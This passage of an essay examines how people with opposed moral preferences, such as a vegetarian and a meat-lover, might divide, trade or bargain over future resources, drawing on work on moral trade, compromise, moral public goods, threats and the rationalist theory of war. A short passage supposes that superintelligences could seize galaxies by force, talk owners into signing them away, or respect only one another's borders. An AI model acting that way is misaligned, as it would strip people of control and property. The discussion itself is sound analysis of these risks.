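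A ban on torture works well because most of the people it restricts don't want to break it. Nadia might also accept a ban on meat if her settlers would be just as happy without it, but Leo would not. If Ruth insists on banning meat too, she and Leo are again arguing about how everyone should live. The missionary may want to ban false worship. Even the ban on torture could start the same argument, since Ruth may well think that factory farms torture their animals.

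The parties would also need a way to decide what goes on the list. If everyone must agree, a single torturer can veto the ban on torture. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if a majority is enough, it may ban things it has little use for but a minority values highly. For example, most people might forbid the tiny euphoric minds, although some utilitarians would regard them as the best thing in the universe.

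### Who would guard the borders?

UniGov enforces its rules with an army, which would be much harder between galaxies. If somebody in Andromeda called the Milky Way for help, the army would arrive about five million years after the call, at the earliest.

*Stratified Utopia* suggests that a galaxy may be much easier to defend than to capture, which would help the division into territories last. But strong defences would protect a torturer as well as a peaceful community, and the police might be unable to get in. If attacking were easier, both police and conquerors could get in.

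The enforcers would therefore probably have to travel with the settlers. AI systems on every ship could refuse to help anyone break the rules, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible. But they are unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system strong enough to prevent the worst threats, or whether it would last.

The AI systems might also not respect human agreements. *On Owning Galaxies*, which criticises the idea that people will be able to exchange shares in AI companies for galaxies, argues that property rights always depend on power. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, but the Spanish had the stronger army and took it. A superintelligence could also take the galaxies by force, or persuade their human owners to sign them away. If there were several superintelligences, they might respect one another's borders but ignore those of humans.

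In the comments, Alexander defended the survival of property as one possibility among many. He thought a successful developer might build an AI that follows its written rules as the company intended. Those rules would probably require it to serve its users and obey national law, so today's governments and property could remain in place.

If he is right, much depends on who writes the rules. The same AI systems that kept Leo out of Ruth's galaxies could keep cattle out of Leo's if they were instructed to treat farming as torture. Ruth and Leo would both want to write those instructions, and the first to build such a system might be able to.

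## Can people with opposed preferences trade instead of fight?

Ruth and Leo might do better to bargain over those instructions than to race to write them. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes a bargain between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants fewer animals to suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty in other countries. He does not think animals matter morally, and he eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian, and he accepts. He gladly gives up meat so that poor people receive several hundred dollars more a year. Victoria cares less about the poor than about animals, but her modest donation roughly doubles what she does for animals.

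Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In a pure moral trade, both parties think the world has improved. His definition also covers cases where only one does, such as when someone pays a stranger to stop eating meat and only the payer thinks the world is better for it.

*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) contrasts moral trade with trade in ordinary goods. Someone who loves raspberries is glad that his neighbour prefers blueberries, because they can swap. Victoria would rather Paul agreed with her about animals, because then she would not have to pay him. Even if people made every possible moral trade, those with external preferences would still wish others were different.

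### When there is something to trade

Victoria and Paul can trade because they care about different things. The contract between Prude and Lewd and the division of space between Daniel and Nadia worked in much the same way.

People can also trade if they care about the same thing to different degrees. Norway pays to keep Brazilian farmers from clearing the rainforest. The farmers may value the forest too, but they need the income more. In the future, most people may care only slightly about how others treat digital minds, and a minority who care a great deal could then cheaply buy better treatment for those minds.

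Ruth could easily make Victoria's bargain with Daniel, but she wants everyone to give up meat. With $100 million, she would pay up to $39 million for a world without meat, which is about half a cent for each of eight billion people. If one person in ten shared her wish and everyone was equally rich, the vegetarians could offer everyone else about 4% more wealth. That might be enough for Daniel. Leo would hate the deal even if he took no part in it, and Ord accepts that a moral trade can make the world worse by outsiders' standards.

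Even direct opponents can sometimes find a trade. Ord imagines two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher, who are each about to give $1,000 to a campaign, hers for gun rights and his for gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both admire. The trade can work even if each believes their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each would then expect the two campaign donations to have the same net effect as giving $500 to their own side, so the trade makes sense to them if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

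Ruth and Leo could do the same with their rival campaigns about meat. The world would eat as much meat as before, but some hungry children would get a meal. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match opposing donations to American political parties in this way, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of legal doubts.

Pelc tested the idea in two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Large majorities seemed open to such trades, even over abortion, though more people accepted them over party politics. People with stronger views, who may also be the most likely to fight, were less willing. Their main worry was that the other side would not keep its word, followed by discomfort at trading in beliefs.

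### A compromise or a gamble

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) considers two opposed groups racing to build the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means removing most wild habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

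But the ecologists care more about the variety of species and about large, majestic animals than about vast numbers of insects. The welfarists could therefore remove about 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. Tomasik guesses that each side would value this compromise at about 60, so both would prefer it to the race.

Ruth and Leo may have a similar opportunity. In the simple model, every gain for Ruth was a loss for Leo, but real preferences usually aren't exactly opposed. Perhaps Leo cares most about herds on open pasture, while Ruth is most distressed by sheds with tens of thousands of chickens. If they closed the sheds and kept the herds, each might get much more than half of what they wanted.

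The terms of a compromise also depend on each side's power. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, the race would be worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. Tomasik calculates that Nash bargaining would then give the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both sides gain, but the welfarists still get much less than they would if the two sides had equal power.

Some agents would rather gamble on getting everything than compromise. Tomasik imagines one that thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give it only a quarter of the possible value, whereas an even chance of getting all the matter is worth half. He thinks such agents are rare. More often, both sides value the gamble and the compromise equally. If one side wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and both have linear preferences, a guaranteed two thirds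 of the resources is worth as much as a two-thirds chance of getting everything. They would then gain from compromising only by avoiding the losses of a fight.

### Hybrid goods

Two groups can improve on a simple split by finding a hybrid good, which serves both groups' values with the same resources. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. They could build one society together whose members are very blissful and very wise, instead of each building a separate society with half the resources.

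With two linear parties who start with equal shares, even a perfect hybrid at most doubles what each gets, because each would have had half anyway. To multiply everyone's value by a hundred, a hundred parties would have to find one thing nearly ideal for all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that parties with linear views will usually gain much even from two-party hybrids. If the best use of a galaxy is very specific under each view, almost any mixture will be poor by both standards.

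Similar values do not necessarily make trade easier. In one example, Annie and Bob both care about worship, but of different gods, and Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia, even though she seems to have more in common with Bob. A temple in an untouched forest might give Annie and Claudia each 80% of what she could get from all their resources, compared with 50% if they split everything. Annie and Bob have no such option, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

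The example assumes that Annie does not mind Bob's worship and only wants resources for her own. If she thinks his religion insults her god, she loses something whenever he builds a temple, even if he uses only his own share of the resources. They are then in the same position as Ruth and Leo.

### Goods that many people want

External preferences can also unite people. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, begins with a thought experiment in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as happy, flourishing civilisations. Each owner values a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations.

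Acting alone, everyone chooses to create copies of themselves. If each person values that at 1 and a galaxy of strangers at 0.001, then agreeing to create flourishing civilisations instead would produce a million such galaxies, worth 1,000 to each person. Everyone would be a thousand times better off by their own preferences, without becoming less selfish.

This works because each person cares what happens in other people's galaxies. Daniel would get nothing from the other 999,999. Caring about other people's galaxies makes Ruth hard to satisfy with a larger share, but it also makes cooperation extremely valuable when people want the same thing.

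Davidson and colleagues then add ordinary comforts. They divide $100 trillion among 10 billion people, which is $10,000 each, and give every person the utility

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is spending on the person's own comforts, y is spending on private projects such as copies, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. The table shows what people would buy, compared with a single ruler who owned everything.

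| | Comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The ruler spends $400 on comforts, the point at which another dollar of them adds only 0.025 to utility, and spends the rest on private projects. Without coordination, each of the 10 billion people does the same. Nobody pays for the shared good, because a dollar spent on it adds only five trillionths to the giver's utility.

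If everyone agrees to contribute together, each dollar a person gives comes with almost $10 billion from others. Together, this money adds 0.05 to that person's utility, twice as much as a dollar spent on private projects. People therefore give up their private projects and cut their spending on comforts to $100 per person. Under this formula, each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

The result depends on invented numbers. These people value a private dollar 5 billion times as much as a shared one, so an agreement among fewer than 5 billion of them would not be worth making. Davidson and colleagues think the real ratio could well be a few thousand or a few million. They conclude that spreading power widely would be good, as long as people can still coordinate.

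Shared goods could also make Ruth and Leo less willing to risk a disaster. On the flatter curve for wealth, their enmity in the race model stopped falling at about 0.4. But suppose both also want as many children as possible to grow up healthy, and whoever wins will pay for this. If that raises the value of the shared future from 1 to 5, their enmity falls to about 0.1. They would still disagree about meat, but with much more to lose, both would take every precaution in the simplest version of the race, using the same numbers as before.

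### Getting everyone to pay

Each person has a reason to break the agreement secretly while the others keep it. In the case of the million galaxies, someone who did this by filling his own galaxy with copies would get about 1,001 instead of 1,000. If everyone did it, each would be back at 1.

People could sign a contract that takes effect only if enough others sign. One person can block a contract that needs every signature, but if it needs only 90%, everyone can hope to be among the 10% who don't pay. Davidson and colleagues model such a contract among 100 million people, each of whom would pay $1. If people value a dollar spent on the shared good a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on themselves, the contract has a 99% chance of success. If they value it only a hundred-thousandth as much, the chance falls to 0.001%, even though each signer would still get a benefit worth $900 for $1.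 People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay.

Davidson and colleagues therefore prefer a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. But a government that can tax everyone to fund healthy children can also tax Leo to fund the closure of his own farm. They admit that a coalition might fund things other people dislike, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers, but they expect such cases to matter less because most people's values are not directly opposed.

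Coordination also matters less if people have different utility functions. Today, many people seem to give a fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good each dollar does. An agreement that multiplied the effect of every dollar would not increase their giving. Spreading wealth can also reduce spending on shared goods. If private wants are limited, a single ruler soon satisfies his own and may spend the rest on something everyone values, whereas billions of people may each satisfy their private wants first.

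To make a deal, people also need a goal in common, because without one they have no shared good to fund. If they already agree on everything, they do not need a deal. People whose values partly overlap may prefer a deal within a smaller group. For example, someone who values his nation's good 100 times as much as everyone's would get ten times as much from an agreement with a billion compatriots as from one with all 10 billion people.

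Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a more speculative way round free riding. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many distant people who reason much as Ruth does. She cannot influence them, but her choice is evidence about theirs. If she pays for a shared good, she can expect many of them to pay too, and if she free-rides, she can expect them to do the same. *Implications of ECL*, an online note, applies this to two factions that could either fight for influence or pay for something both value. A member of one faction who pays has some evidence that members of the other are doing the same on distant planets. This argument will persuade only people who accept an unusual view of rational choice. The note also expresses doubt that the rivalry between AI laboratories, or between the United States and China, is mainly a conflict between values that cover the whole universe.

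### Threats

Caring about what happens everywhere also makes a person easier to extort. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her resources. If he gives in, she will use them for something he thinks worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Bob would consider either outcome worse than a world without Alice, whereas he would benefit from an honest trade with her.

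Alice could not threaten Daniel this way, because she would have to harm him or something he enjoys, and a locked door or a strong border might stop her. But she can threaten Ruth from another galaxy without touching her or her property. Under the logarithmic formula, Ruth would pay up to 39% of her wealth to stop a meatless world from going back to eating as much meat as people like. If a second extortionist made the same threat, she would pay up to 39% of what was left, for a total of up to 63% of her original wealth.

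Ruth could vow never to pay. If Alice believed her, making the threat would be pointless. But Alice could vow to carry out her threat whatever Ruth does, and if both keep their word, the animals suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that carrying out threats, even on a small scale, could ruin much of the future's value if bad things count for more than good ones. If suffering counts ten times as much as an equal amount of happiness, using a tenth of all resources to carry out threats would more than cancel the good done with the rest.

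It can be hard to tell a threat from an offer. When Leo asks Ruth to pay him to close his farm, he may be a farmer who would otherwise have kept it open. But someone else might start a farm only because he has heard that Ruth pays people to close them. Ord calls this a problem of counterfactual trust, because each party has to believe that the other would have acted differently without the deal. Even Paul cannot be sure that he would have kept eating meat without it. Ord thinks false offers will not make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering to pay if they thought payments made things worse. That reply does not apply to Alice, because she can make a threat even if nobody has ever offered to pay.

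Pooling money for shared goods carries a similar risk, because someone can threaten the whole group with something all its members hate. Davidson and colleagues do not expect such threats to outweigh the benefits for the group itself. But the threats might outweigh the benefits for people who care more about preventing terrible things than about creating good ones.

### Why people fight when they could bargain

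If both sides lose something by fighting, they should be able to find a bargain that both prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two states that have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each state, and both should prefer any division that gives each of them more than that.

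The same reasoning applies to Ruth and Leo, even if they disagree completely about meat. Say they have equal chances of winning a war, and fighting it would lower each one's utility by a fifth of the difference between their ideal worlds. Both should then prefer a compromise to war if it falls between 30% and 70% of the way from Leo's ideal to Ruth's, though neither would be happy with it.

Fearon describes three obstacles that could still lead rational states into war.

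**Private information.** Each state knows its own strength and determination better than the other does, and it can get better terms by exaggerating them. If both are certain they will win, each thinks war is worth $80, so no division of $100 can satisfy both.

Superintelligent advisers could correct many honest mistakes about who would win a fight. If both sides' advisers had the same evidence, they should reach the same estimate. But each side would still have reasons to hide evidence, and its adviser might be very good at bluffing. Inspections might help, unless a rival that inspects a state's best weapon also learns how to defeat it.

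Accurate estimates of the chance of winning may matter even more to the rich. Suppose a war would destroy half of each side's wealth but kill nobody, and Ruth and Leo each care about meat at θ = 0.5. If they have $100 million each, losing half would lower each one's utility by only 0.001 on the flatter curve. Both would then prefer a bargain to war only if it fell between 49.8% and 50.2% of the way to Ruth's ideal. If each side overestimated its chance of winning by a single percentage point, no bargain would seem better than war to both. On the logarithmic curve, losing half their wealth would lower their utility so much that each would rather surrender totally than fight.

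But better information can also make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that as Britain learned more about Hitler during 1939, it became more certain that it was unwilling to give him what he wanted.

Two states may both prefer a deal to war and still fail to make one, because one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. Powell shows that this can cause war when power is shifting quickly. Suppose a war between Leo and Ruth would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, and both care about the long run. If Leo expects Ruth's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points, he does better to attack now. Ruth would like to promise not to use her future strength against him, but he has no reason to believe her.

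A large lead in AI could shift power that fast. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this problem in particular creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The iron-clad contracts that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from superintelligence would solve the problem if people could sign them in time. But the systems that could enforce them may not exist until someone has won the race, and the winner may then see no need to sign.

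Ordinary promises are easier to secure. Victoria can show Paul her donation receipts, and either of them can put money in escrow that they lose if they cheat. Neither method would do much to restrain someone who controlled a superintelligence.

Two sides may fight over something they cannot divide, such as a throne, if neither will accept the other's candidate. Fearon finds this less convincing than other explanations for war, because states can pay each other, bring other issues into the deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. In 1870, nobody seems to have suggested that the two candidates for the Spanish throne reign in alternate years, but Fearon attributes this to political convention rather than to a throne being impossible to share.

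Powell goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are another problem of keeping promises. If Ruth and Leo have equal chances of winning a war over whether the world eats meat, they could toss a coin instead. Each would have the same chance of getting their way, without the destruction. The hard part is making the loser accept the result, which a binding contract could do. With such a contract, people could also settle a dispute over a holy site by lot, although many believers would find this outrageous.

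### What Leo would sell

Contracts and good advice could therefore prevent many wars between people with opposed preferences. But if two people want opposite things and care about nothing else, no contract can make both of them happier with the world than an even chance of getting their way would. If they also care about other things, a deal requires one of them to give way in return for something else.

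Suppose Ruth offers to pay Leo to give up meat completely. She is the only buyer, he is the only meat eater, and they are equally rich. If both care at θ = 0.5 on the logarithmic curve, they cannot agree, because she will pay at most 39% of her wealth and he wants at least 65% of his. They can agree only if he cares less than she does. The table shows the largest θ at which Leo would still sell, for both wealth curves.

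| Wealth of each | Logarithm | Flatter curve |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| $1 million | 0.33 | 0.045 |
| $100 million | 0.33 | 0.0005 |

On the logarithmic curve, growth doesn't change whether Leo will sell, because Ruth's offer and his price rise in proportion. On the flatter curve, his price rises faster than her offer. At $100,000 he will sell if he cares less than half as much as she does, but at $100 million he will sell only if he cares less than roughly a thousandth as much, because another $100 million would hardly improve his life.

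Offering money can also backfire. Tomasik notes that it can make people less willing to compromise on something they hold sacred. They are more open to exchanging it for something else they hold sacred. Leo might refuse $100 million but close his farm if Ruth could guarantee that nobody would ever build on the valley where his grandparents are buried. This would work only if he cared about the valley at least as much as about everyone eating meat.
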